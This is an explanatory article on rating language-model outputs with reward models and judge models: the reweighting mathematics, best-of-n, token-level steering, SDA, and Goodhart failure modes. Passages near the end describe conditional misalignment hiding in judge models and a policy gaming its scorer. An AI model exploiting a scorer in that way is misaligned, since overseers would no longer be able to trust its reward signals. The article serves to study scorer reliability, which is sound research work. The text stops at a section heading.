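# Scoring a language model's candidate outputs with a second model, and what happens when the scorer is wrong

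## What a second scorer does when a language model writes

A language model can write many different answers to the same prompt. A scorer is a second function that rates those answers. Its ratings can determine which answer a user sees, which word the model writes next, or what the model learns in training.

Suppose a user asks in January whether it will rain in Lisbon on the first Saturday of June, and the model drafts three candidates. The numbers are invented.

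| Candidate | How often the model writes it, among these three | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A. "Yes, so pack an umbrella." | 50% | 0.5 |
| B. "Nobody can forecast one day that far ahead, but June in Lisbon is usually dry." | 20% | 2.0 |
| C. "Weather has fascinated people for centuries." | 30% | −1.0 |

Without the scores, the language model gives answer A half of the time. A program that collects all three candidates and returns the one with the highest score gives answer B every time. The program uses the same language model and adds only the scores in the right-hand column, so its answer depends heavily on where those scores came from.

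### Where the candidates come from

A language model is a probability distribution over text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it gives any possible output y to a prompt x a probability by multiplying one factor per token:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

To get each factor, the network computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results to get probabilities. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it draws an end marker. This is called sampling, and it is why the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Before the exponentiation, the program divides the logits by a setting called temperature. At temperatures near zero, it almost always picks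 the most likely token. A temperature of one leaves the model's learned distribution unchanged, and higher temperatures make the probabilities more even.

A language model's most probable output is not always its best. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of text generation methods, collects evidence of this. Exact search for the most probable translation often returned an empty sentence, and always taking the likeliest token can get a model stuck repeating itself. One reason is that the most probable sequence can be atypical. If a coin lands heads 51% of the time, for example, the likeliest single sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but a typical sequence is about half tails. Plain sampling has the opposite problem, because it occasionally draws a very unlikely token and the text stops making sense.

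Probability is therefore a poor stand-in for quality, and developers add a separate measure. The language model that proposes the candidates, before any scorer has acted, is the base model. (Many authors reserve that name for a model with no training beyond predicting text. Where scorers are concerned, it can just as well be a finished assistant.)

### Kinds of scorer

The simplest scorer is a rule written by a person. BLEU, in machine translation, and ROUGE, in summarization, count the words and phrases that an output shares with texts written by people. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) explains that, for problems with a known answer, hand-made rules check whether the candidate's answer matches it and return yes or no. Such rules take little compute, but they can misjudge correct answers in an unexpected form and cannot properly assess open-ended ones. A rule that gave a point for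 the word "usually" would pick answer B in the Lisbon case, but it would give the same point to "It usually snows."

A reward model learns its ratings from comparisons. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed people pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. They then took a language model, added a final layer that outputs a single number, and adjusted the whole network until its numbers predicted the choices. The link between numbers and choices is a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model. If r(B) and r(A) are the scores of two candidates, then

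P(people prefer B to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(B) − r(A))))

In the Lisbon example the scores differ by 1.5, so the formula predicts that people will choose B over A about 82% of the time. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeler's choice. If the labeler picks B, the penalty is 0.20. If the labeler picks A, it is 1.70, and training adjusts the network's weights to bring the two scores closer together or reverse their order. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 such comparisons. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained the reward models for a question-answering system on about 16,000 comparisons and counted a tie as half a preference for each answer.

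Only the differences between scores matter in this formula, because adding ten to every score changes no prediction. Stiennon and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point themselves, by giving the human-written summaries an average score of 0. The size of a difference reflects how reliably people choose one output over the other, not how much better it is, so a trivial improvement that every labeler notices produces a wider gap than a vital correction that most of them miss. The formula also places all candidates on a single scale, so no set of scores can fit the preferences of people who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

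A judge model is a language model that rates or compares outputs according to written instructions. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) prints in full a prompt for rating coherence alone from 0 to 100, under which a completely incorrect answer may still score 100. Rather than using a single reply, *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) averages the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge model gives each one, so 60% on "30" and 40% on "40" makes a score of 34. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) replaces ratings with questions such as "Is the answer correct?", and the score is a weighted sum of the log-probabilities that the evaluating models give to the desired reply.

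The distinction between reward models and judge models has become less clear. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) defines generative reward models as models that write out a judgment in words before giving a preference. Many of them are specially trained for the task, unlike off-the-shelf judge models.

Finally, the model that wrote the candidates can also rate them. In *Reflect* (2026), a model answers with a list of principles in its prompt, evaluates its answer against them, criticizes it and revises it, without further training. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model write answers, judge them, and then judge its own judgments, and they used the results to train it further. Self-rating needs no second model and few or no human labels, but the model may fail to notice its own mistakes.

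### Where a score can act

The Lisbon program drew n finished outputs and returned the one with the highest score, a method known as best-of-n. Best-of-n works with any language model that returns text, even if the developer cannot see the model's internals. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) used it on school mathematics. The system drew 100 solutions to each problem and returned the one that a trained verifier rated most likely to be correct.

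A scorer can also influence the choice of each next token. Welleck and colleagues describe reward-augmented decoding, which takes the k most likely next tokens, has the scorer rate the text so far with each one appended, and adds a multiple of that rating to the token's logit before sampling. This steers the text as it is being written, but the scorer has to rate unfinished text, and do so k times for every token. Given only the word "Yes", for example, it would have to estimate how the sentence will continue.

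In the third use, the score is the reward in training. The model being trained, called the policy, writes an output, the scorer rates it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy's weights to make highly rated outputs more probable. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty for diverging from the starting model, partly to keep the policy's outputs similar to the text the scorer was trained on. The scorer is no longer needed after training, though its influence remains in the policy's weights. All three uses make highly rated text more probable than it is under the base model, and one formula describes much of what they do.

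The same scorer can give different results depending on how it is used. Nakano and colleagues started with a model trained to imitate human demonstrations, then used one reward model both to pick the best of 64 answers and, separately, to train the model by reinforcement learning. People preferred the best-of-64 answer to a single answer from the starting model 68% of the time. They preferred the reinforcement-trained model's answer to the starting model's 58% of the time. Best-of-64 uses far more computation per question, and in this system it also had 64 chances to find useful web pages, so the gap is weak evidence about which method is better in general. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues observe that developers increasingly use best-of-n and related search methods instead of ordinary sampling. They show that standard reinforcement learning is then no longer optimal, because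 it ignores the later selection step.

### From reranking to reward models

The idea is older than large language models. Researchers in parsing and speech recognition had long used a fast system to list likely candidates and a slower one to reorder them, which they called reranking. *A Smorgasbord of Features for Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, Gildea and colleagues, 2004) applied this to Chinese–English translation, with 1,000 candidates per sentence and many extra scores, many of them based on grammar. The best combination raised BLEU from 31.6 to 32.9. A selector that already knew the reference translations could have reached 45.3 from a list of about that length, so the scorers mostly missed the good translations available. The most useful single score came from a simple word-by-word translation model, and none of the grammatical scores gave a statistically significant gain. In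 2020 Stiennon and colleagues built on earlier attempts to train summarizers with human feedback, using larger models and supervising the labelers more closely. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries. Systems with a second scorer followed in 2021 for question answering, from Nakano and colleagues, and for mathematics, with the 100-solution verifier.

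### The phrase "meta-alignment scorer"

There is no settled term for a scorer that applies broad standards such as coherence or good values. "Meta-alignment scorer" sounds like one but has no fixed meaning in the literature, and similar terms refer to different things. In *Toward Evaluative Thinking*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) use a "meta reward model" that periodically rewrites a judge model's instructions during training so that the policy cannot keep exploiting them. *MetaAligner* (2024) presents a model that adapts another model's answers to objectives such as honesty. In *SANE* (2026), "meta-evaluation" means testing the evaluator.

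"Meta-alignment scorer" most naturally means a scorer that rates candidates against a higher-level standard, such as consistency with values that the model or its developer has stated. If the assistant in the Lisbon case has a principle against overstating its certainty, such a scorer should mark answer A down for violating it. The plain word "scorer" covers this too, although the standard is ambitious.

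### Three ways to be misaligned

A scorer gives each output a proxy score, which is meant to represent the output's actual quality, or true score. Welleck and colleagues describe two steps between the true score and the proxy. A reward function approximates which outputs a user finds more acceptable, and a learned scoring function approximates the reward function. Errors can enter at either step. If the scorer is a language model, they can also come from flaws that model already had.

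A badly specified scorer accurately applies the wrong standard, so more data of the same kind won't fix it. The maths verifier learned from labels that marked a solution correct if its final answer was correct, so a lucky solution with faulty reasoning counted as a good one. Human ratings can have the same problem. In an earlier summarization project, which Stiennon and colleagues set out to improve on, labelers gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. Researchers can find this kind of error by taking outputs that the scorer rated exactly as its rule, labels or instructions demanded, and asking the people whose standard it was meant to follow whether the ratings are right. Stiennon and colleagues compared labelers' judgments with researchers' throughout their project, and by the end the two groups agreed 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with one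 another only 73% of the time, so the intended standard was itself somewhat unclear.

A scorer can learn the wrong criteria even from sound comparisons. Comparing texts with edited versions is a good way to detect this. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small improvements to summaries. When the edits also shortened the summary, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, which suggests a bias towards longer text. A scorer can also fail on text unlike its training data. Och and colleagues tried a grammatical parser as a scorer, and it gave ungrammatical machine output a higher average probability than human translations, partly because the machine output used more common words. High accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore weak evidence that a scorer is reliable. *EvoRS* (2026) concludes from a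 review of earlier work that developers have to check a scorer on the outputs that the policy produces during training, since those change as the policy does.

The remaining possibility is that the judge model has unwanted tendencies of its own. A judge whose training left it inclined to flatter could have good instructions and rate answers about the weather accurately, but its ratings would still err in the same direction wherever flattery is at stake. An average over ordinary test cases could easily miss that. Narrow training can lead to harmful behaviour on unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* reports that common countermeasures can hide this behaviour, so that it appears only in certain contexts. The finding concerns models that answer questions, but a judge model is the same sort of system, and it seems rash to assume that its ratings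 are immune.

The relevant evidence is a rating that changes when it should not. A tester can keep the candidate fixed, vary its supposed author or the surrounding conversation, and compare the results with those of people and unrelated judge models. *SANE* automates a related check. It generates pairs of cases whose scores should have a known relation and counts how often a judge model's scores satisfy it. Its main comparison of eleven judge models leaves out Opus 5 because that model generated the test cases.

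A scorer's preference for long answers can have any of these causes. The judge prompt in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) lists "level of detail" among the qualities to rate, so some preference for length would follow from the specification, and the remedy would be to rewrite the prompt. The reward model of Stiennon and colleagues favoured length more than the people whose preferences it was supposed to predict did, which calls for better comparisons. If a judge model still favoured length after being instructed not to, it would make sense to try a different judge.

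## How a score changes the probabilities

The calculation behind much of what a scorer does takes the base model's probability for each output, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the score, and rescales the results so that they again sum to one. The usual factor is an exponential:

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/b) / Z

Here p₀(y) is the base model's probability of writing output y for a given prompt, r(y) is the score, and b is a positive number that the developer chooses. Z is the sum of p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/b) over all possible outputs. The probabilities stay close to the base model's when b is large and depend more on the score as b shrinks. As in the Bradley–Terry formula, only differences between scores matter, because a constant added to every score cancels out in the division by Z. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving b.

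### Where the formula comes from

The exponential is the exact solution to a compromise. The developer wants a high average score, but also wants the new distribution p to stay close to the base model, which is the source of its fluency and knowledge. KL divergence measures how far p has moved:

KL(p‖p₀) = sum over all y of p(y) × log(p(y)/p₀(y))

The logarithm is the natural one, so the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The developer looks for the p that maximizes

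J(p) = average score under p − b × KL(p‖p₀)

so b is a price, in points of score, for each nat of departure from the base model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually pursues this same objective by adjusting the policy's weights.

To find the best p, write p* for the reweighted distribution above, take its logarithm and solve for the score:

r(y) = b × log(p*(y)/p₀(y)) + b × log Z

Put this in place of the score in J(p). The terms in p₀ cancel, leaving

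J(p) = b × log Z − b × KL(p‖p*)

The first term does not depend on p. The second lowers the total unless p equals p*, so the reweighted distribution is the unique solution to the developer's problem.

The penalty would be useful even with a perfect scorer. Without it, the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring output, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They call this distribution collapse and argue that nobody would want a language model that produces only one text, however good.

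### A scorer that overrates one answer

Suppose a user asks why a program crashes. Candidate A is vague, B names the real cause, and C is detailed and confident but wrong. The base model generates them with probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the scorer assigns them scores of 0, 1 and 3.

At b = 1 the factors are exp(0) = 1, exp(1) = 2.72 and exp(3) = 20.09. Multiplying by the base probabilities gives 0.60, 0.82 and 2.01, which sum to 3.42, and dividing by that sum gives the third row of the table. (Rounding means that some rows do not add up to exactly one.)

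| | A | B (truly good) | C | Average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| b = 5 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| b = 1 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 2.00 | 0.77 |
| b = 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 2.86 | 1.95 |

The average score rises all the way down the table. The chance of a good answer rises slightly, from 0.30 to 0.32, and then falls to 0.05. As b shrinks, a candidate gains probability only while its score is above the current average. B has a score of 1, so it gains until the average reaches 1, at b ≈ 2.7. Its probability peaks there at just under 0.325. As b shrinks further, probability moves from both A and B to C.

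A gentle setting helps here because the scorer is partly right. It correctly ranks B above A, and when b is large, most of the probability that moves comes from A. A developer who saw only the average score would have no reason to stop at 2.7.

### The score as evidence

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. The base model's distribution is the prior, or starting belief. The factor exp(r(y)/b) plays the part of the evidence, and the reweighted distribution is the posterior, or revised belief. Dividing the formula for C by the formula for A removes Z and shows how much the evidence counts:

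p(C)/p(A) = p₀(C)/p₀(A) × exp((r(C) − r(A))/b)

The base model writes A six times as often as C. The scores multiply the odds of C over A by 1.8 at b = 5, by about 20 at b = 1, and by about 400 at b = 0.5.

For a reward model trained on comparisons, the Bradley–Terry formula gives exp(r(C) − r(A)) as the predicted odds that people prefer C to A. Reweighting with b = 1 multiplies the base model's odds of C over A by these predicted odds. With b = 0.5, it multiplies them by the square of the predicted odds, as if a second, independent panel had judged the two answers and agreed. Since there is no second panel, a b below 1 overstates the evidence on this reading.

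Korbak and colleagues value the Bayesian view mainly because it separates choosing a target distribution from sampling from it. Either step can go wrong, and if a flawed scorer gives the wrong target, a better sampling method only gets closer to that wrong target. They acknowledge that the view is incomplete. For example, it does not explain why the average score in one set of training experiments grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. Korbak (2024) also shows in his thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, that reinforcement learning from human feedback is a special case of a wider family of methods that fit a model to a chosen target. The exponential is therefore a common choice of target, but not the only one. For instance, if a dialogue system must never swear, the developer can give outputs with a swear word a factor of zero and all others a factor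 of one.

### Adding a second score

Developers often care about more than one quality. With a helpfulness score r₁ and a coherence score r₂, the natural extension is

p(y) is proportional to p₀(y) × exp((r₁(y) + r₂(y))/b)

Adding the scores in the exponent multiplies their factors. Suppose A, B and C have helpfulness scores of 0, 1 and 3, and a coherence scorer that checks each explanation against the code in the prompt gives them 1, 1 and −2. The sums are 1, 2 and 1. At b = 1, the chance of returning B rises from 0.24 with helpfulness alone to 0.54 with both scores.

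A wrong explanation can also be coherent. If the second scorer only checks for internal contradictions, it might give scores of 0, 1 and 2. The sums are then 0, 2 and 5. C's probability rises to 0.84, and B's falls to 0.13. Adding the scores treats them as independent evidence, so if both scorers reward length or a confident tone, that quality counts twice. A second scorer helps to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first.

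Helpfulness and coherence scores have no common unit, so the developer has to choose a weight for each. Adding the scores also allows trade-offs that the developer may not want, since an output that contradicts itself can still get the highest total if its helpfulness score is high enough. A developer who regards coherence as a requirement would need a cut-off instead of a sum.

### Approximating the formula with n candidates

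Nobody can compute Z for real text, because that would require listing every output the language model might write. Best-of-n avoids the problem because it needs only n draws and their scores. In the crash example, it returns A only if all n draws are A, which has probability 0.6ⁿ. It returns C if at least one draw is C, which has probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ. It returns B with the remaining probability, 0.9ⁿ − 0.6ⁿ. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves the general rule that an output's probability is the chance that all n draws score no higher than it does, minus the chance that all n score lower.

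With four candidates, the program returns B 53% of the time and C 34%. With ten, B falls to 34% and C rises to 65%, and with 64, the program returns C 99.9% of the time. B's probability rises and then falls, as before, but best-of-4 returns B more often than the reweighting formula does at any b, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. C's two-point lead over B has the same effect as a lead of 0.01. This helps here because C's lead is a mistake, but it would make the results worse if C deserved the lead.

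The KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model is log n − (n−1)/n. The derivation starts by assigning each output its percentile u in the scorer's ranking, from 0 to 1. If no single output is common, the percentile of a base model draw is equally likely to take any value in that range, and the highest of n draws has density n × uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(n × uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, which equals log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n. The divergence is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.17 for n = 64 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Doubling the number of candidates adds just under 0.7 nats, so best-of-n moves away from the base model slowly and takes a lot of computation to do so.

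Beirami and colleagues show that this formula, which researchers long treated as exact, is an upper bound. It is a good approximation only when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the n draws. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. In the crash example at n = 64, the formula gives 3.17, but the true value is 2.29. The error should be small for essays and large for yes-or-no questions.

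A best-of-n output can outscore a fresh draw from the base model at most n/(n+1) of the time, which is 98.5% for n = 64. The 68% that Nakano and colleagues measured is well below that limit, partly because people disagree with one another and partly because the scorer makes errors.

Soft best-of-n adds the exponential to this procedure. It draws n candidates and then picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/b). As b approaches zero it turns into ordinary best-of-n. With b fixed and n growing, it converges to the ideal reweighted distribution, according to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025). With few candidates it stays closer to the base model. At n = 2 and b = 1 it returns B 36% of the time, against 24% for the ideal distribution, because C appears among two draws only 19% of the time and cannot win when it is absent. (Readers of the literature should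 check the notation. The symbol λ stands for b in that paper and for 1/b in the next one.)

Soft best-of-n has two settings, while Best-of-Poisson, from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025), has one. It draws a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with the result. A fixed n gives each percentile u a weight of n × uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging those weights over the Poisson distribution gives (μu + 1) × exp(μ(u − 1)), which is close to a pure exponential, as in the ideal formula. Khalaf and colleagues found that, at the same average score, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence was at most 0.007 nats above the ideal. This result assumes scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is true of percentiles by construction but generally not of raw scores. The method therefore closely matches the ideal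 formula applied to percentiles, where the size of C's two-point lead over B again has no effect.

### Steering one token at a time

All these methods write complete outputs and throw most of them away. Steering each token as the model writes avoids the waste, but it needs a forecast. Let s be the text so far and v a possible next token. Under the reweighted distribution, the exact probability of v is

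p(v | s) = p₀(v | s) × W(s, v) / W(s)

where W(s) is the average of exp(r/b) over all the ways in which the base model might finish the text s, and W(s, v) is the same average once v has been added. The correct factor for a token therefore depends on everything that could follow it. As Khalaf and colleagues note, the number of continuations grows exponentially with the remaining length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens left to write, there are about 10⁹⁴ of them.

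Practical methods replace W with an estimate. The simplest case is a yes-or-no attribute, such as whether a translation is formal. If the developer wants only outputs with the attribute, W(s, v) is the probability that the finished text will have it. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a small classifier to estimate this probability, using labeled texts cut off at every possible point. The classifier learns to predict the finished text's label from each fragment. During writing, the program multiplies the base model's probability for each of the 200 most likely tokens by the classifier's prediction, then rescales the results to sum to 1. For several attributes, it multiplies by the prediction for each one, which is correct if the attributes are independent given the text.

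In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), Mudgal, Lee and colleagues extend the idea to numerical scores. They train a network, called a value predictor, to estimate the average final score if the base model finishes the text from a given point. They then multiply each token's probability by the exponential of that estimate. They also prove that FUDGE's training method leads to the same kind of predictor.

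The exact formula averages the exponentials of the scores, so steering by the average score only approximates it. In the crash example, suppose that A and C both begin with "The" and B begins with "Line". At b = 1, the exact probability of starting with "Line" is B's share, 0.24. The average score is 1 after "Line" and 0.43 after "The", since one in seven texts that begin with "The" is C. Steering by these averages gives "Line" a probability of 0.43, because averaging the scores first understates the effect of C's small chance of a very high score. This helps here because C's score is a mistake, but it would do harm if C were the best answer. Mudgal and colleagues note that their token-level objective is more restrictive than the one for whole outputs.

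The same predictor also works on blocks of text. The program writes K versions of the next few tokens, keeps the one with the highest predicted value, and repeats the process for the next block. Mudgal and colleagues report that this method reached the same average score as best-of-n with up to ten times fewer candidates. The program can also show text to the user after the first block, whereas best-of-n has to finish every candidate first.

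Other researchers assign rewards to individual tokens. A common approach spreads the score of a whole text over its words, but Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMdoctor* that this can give high rewards to neutral words such as "and" just so that the rewards add up to the text's score. They instead run one model under two prompts, one asking for helpful, accurate answers and the other for answers that leave out critical information. They treat a token as important if its probability differs greatly between the two prompts. An important token gets a positive reward if it comes from an answer that people preferred and a negative one if it comes from a rejected answer, while unimportant tokens get zero. A small "doctor" model learns from these rewards. Its probabilities are then raised to an adjustable power and multiplied by those of the large model.

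Sequential Monte Carlo spreads the risk of a bad forecast over many drafts, say 100, written in parallel. Every few tokens, the program forecasts how well each draft will score, copies the promising ones and drops the others. Once the drafts are finished, it corrects their weights using the actual scores. With enough drafts, the result approaches the ideal distribution even if the forecasts were poor, but poor forecasts greatly increase the number of drafts needed.

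RAIN, by Li, Wei and colleagues (2023), uses the base model to score its own unfinished text, so it needs no trained predictor. The program builds a tree of possible continuations, each a few tokens long. It follows a branch to its end, prompts the model to classify the text so far as harmful or harmless, and scores the answer −1 or +1. It repeats the prompt with the answer labels swapped, since a model may choose "A" over "B" whatever the labels mean. It then updates the average score of every step on that branch, and of similar steps on neighbouring branches, before returning to the start and searching again. The search favours steps with a high average score, a high base probability and few earlier visits. When the search ends, the program chooses the next few tokens according to how often the search visited them, fixes them in place, and repeats the process for the tokens that follow.

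With LLaMA 30B, RAIN raised the share of harmless answers from 82% to 97% without making them less helpful, as assessed by GPT-4. Truthfulness improved by a smaller 5% in a model that had already been through alignment training. Visit counts have no exact relation to the formula, so RAIN is best seen as a search that similarly favors high-scoring outputs.

### A current case: SDA

SDA (Steering-Driven Distribution Alignment) uses a judge model's rating to change a language model's token probabilities directly, without training. Xia and Deng (2026) built it for open models because it needs the full list of these probabilities.

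The model first answers the user's question in the ordinary way, and a judge model, GPT-4.1, rates the answer with a number S of up to 100. A formula turns the rating into a strength a:

a = 2 × (1/(1 + exp(1 − 100/S)) − 0.5)

A perfect rating of 100 gives a = 0, a rating of 50 gives 0.46, and a rating of 25 gives 0.91. The extended version of *SDA* (2025) explains that the curve is steepest in the middle, so very bad drafts all get nearly full strength and very good ones get almost none.

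The model then writes a new answer. For each token, the program computes the probabilities twice, once from the question alone (P₁) and once from the question together with an instruction such as a request to be honest (P₂). It combines them as

log P = log P₂ + k × a × (log P₂ − log P₁)

where k is a whole number that the developer sets. (The published equation lists the two distributions in an order that would reverse the sign of the bracket, but the accompanying explanation makes the intended direction clear.) Tokens that the instruction made more likely become more likely still.

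Suppose the next word is either "Yes" or "Probably". The model gives "Probably" a 20% chance when it sees only the question, and 50% when the instruction is added. With k = 2, a rating of 100 leaves that probability at 50%, a rating of 50 raises it to 78%, and a rating of 25 raises it to 92%.

Finally, the program adjusts the temperature at every token, while the rating stays fixed for the whole answer. The program measures how much P₁ and P₂ differ using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL divergence that cannot exceed log 2. The temperature falls where the two differ most, which is where the instruction matters most, and the choice of token becomes more predictable.

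SDA's main step is the reweighting formula with the instructed model in place of the base model, log(P₂/P₁) in place of the score, and b equal to 1/(k × a). The instruction sets the direction of the shift, and the judge's rating sets only its strength. This limits the damage from a bad rating, but not from a badly worded instruction. If GPT-4.1 overrates a poor draft, the user gets the instructed model with little extra steering. If it underrates a good draft, the steering is too strong but still in the direction the instruction sets.

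Xia and Deng tested SDA on eight open models and five datasets. They report average gains of 64.4% in helpfulness, 30% in honesty and 11.5% in harmlessness. Each gain is wins minus losses as a share of all comparisons, so 64.4% would mean about 82 wins in 100 if there were no ties. The first two figures match the results without gibberish answers and the third matches the results with them, but this makes little difference. Some individual results were negative. On one set of harmful questions, the smaller Vicuna model lost more harmlessness comparisons than it won, by 8.6% of the total.

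Two features of the tests make the gains hard to interpret. GPT-4.1 both set the steering strength and judged the results, so any bias in its judgments could appear as an improvement. The baseline models also received no instruction, and adding the instruction to the prompt might have produced much of the gain by itself. In a test on one Llama 2 model, steering without the temperature step beat the uninstructed model by 57.9% on helpfulness, but that figure includes the instruction's effect. Comparing SDA with the same model given only the instruction would show what the rating adds.

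### Outputs the base model almost never writes

Reweighting multiplies probabilities, so an output with a base probability of zero stays at zero whatever its score. Rare outputs are nearly as hard to reach. Suppose the crash has an obscure cause, and the base model names it once in a million answers. To give that answer an even chance, its score would have to exceed all the others by 13.8 × b. A scorer might well rate it that highly, but only once the program has drawn it. Best-of-n can never return an output with more than n times its base probability, so with 1,000 candidates the chance is at most one in a thousand. An even chance of drawing the answer takes about 693,000 candidates.

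Token-level methods can get a model to write text it almost never produces alone. Yang and Klein gave GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, the first lines of the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and asked for second lines that kept the meter, rhymed and ended a sentence. The model alone never succeeded. With three FUDGE predictors, one for each property, it succeeded 44% of the time, although its text was less grammatical. Shakespeare's own lines passed the automatic check only 45% of the time, mostly because the check is imperfect. The predictors had learned from the model's own writing, which contained essentially no correct couplets.

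This is possible because the effects of many small shifts multiply. Raising ten tokens in a row from 10% to 50% each makes the whole sequence almost ten million times as likely, though no single token is an unusual choice for the base model. These methods depend on the base model giving each token enough probability to be considered. FUDGE considers only the 200 most likely tokens at each step, so it cannot choose a token outside that list.

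The predictor also has to identify which steps to favour. A small network can easily learn meter and rhyme. But to steer a model towards the cause of a crash that the model could not diagnose, the predictor would have to identify the cause, which would mean supplying the answer itself. Shen and colleagues describe a similar limit in earlier methods that use a small reward model to guide a large language model token by token. The large model ends up imitating the small one, so its greater ability is wasted.

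## What proofs show about selecting with an imperfect score

In the crash example, selection went wrong because the scorer overrated one answer by a known amount. Developers seldom know their scorer's mistakes that precisely, but they can make assumptions about how large and how common the mistakes are, and whether they depend on the quality of the output. Several proofs start from such assumptions. Their conclusions range from steady improvement to a complete loss of the gain, mostly because their assumptions about the errors differ.

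### Noise that has nothing to do with quality

The mildest assumption is that the scorer reports

U = V + X

where V is the true score and X is random noise, independent of V. Suppose both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Half of the variation in U then comes from V, so outputs with a proxy score of U have an average true score of U/2.

The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77. The proxy score has a standard deviation of √2, so the output it selects from 16 candidates has an average proxy score of 2.50. That output's average true score is 1.25, compared with 1.77 if a perfect scorer had made the selection. With 1,000 candidates, the proxy score averages 4.58 and the true score 2.29. The average true score is half the average proxy score for any number of candidates, and both keep rising as candidates are added. If the noise had three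 times the variance, the true score would average a quarter of the proxy score.

Khalaf and colleagues compare these overestimates to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and pays too much. Such overestimates are also the simplest case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, lists four mechanisms behind the law, following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. These overestimates are an example of regressional Goodhart, in which the proxy, here the score, is imperfectly correlated with the goal.

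According to *Embedded Agency*, regressional Goodhart seems the easiest kind to beat, because Bayes' rule supplies the correction. In this example, the correction halves every score, which makes the estimates accurate on average but leaves the ranking, and so the program's choice, unchanged. The correction can change the choice when the scorer is noisier on some candidates than on others. A score of 3 with a noise variance of 3 corresponds to an average true score of 0.75, while a score of 2 with a noise variance of 1 corresponds to 1, so the program should pick the candidate that scored 2.

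### A rare flaw with a very high score

Now suppose that one output in 1,000 has a flaw, such as a convincing but invented reference, that always earns it the highest score, although its true score is −5. Best-of-n returns a flawed candidate whenever there is one. The chance that at least one of n candidates has the flaw is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 1.6% for n = 16 and 63% for n = 1,000.

| Candidates (n) | Chance of returning a flawed output | Average true score, noise only | Average true score, noise and flaw |
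|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 | −0.01 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.25 | 1.15 |
| 40 | 3.9% | 1.53 | 1.27 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.77 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.29 | −2.32 |

The true score peaks at around 40 candidates and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. Ordinary testing would probably miss the problem. Someone who read 100 outputs from the base model would have a 90% chance of seeing no flawed ones. If the scorer made no other mistakes, it would rank 99.8% of output pairs correctly.

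In extremal Goodhart, the score tracks quality among typical outputs, but strong selection reaches outputs for which that relationship no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the behavior changes sharply.

The other two kinds depend on why the score and quality are correlated. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes causal Goodhart as the case where the link between proxy and goal is not causal, so changing one may not change the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a scorer that has learned to reward length because informative answers tend to be longer. Selecting by that score then favors longer answers that are no better.

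In adversarial Goodhart, someone or something games the proxy. This cannot happen in the two numerical examples, because their candidates come from a base model that does not take the scorer into account. It could happen with a policy that can work out how the scorer behaves. The models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* were too weak for such strategies, and the paper advises caution in extrapolating its results to stronger models.

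### How many times the true score can turn

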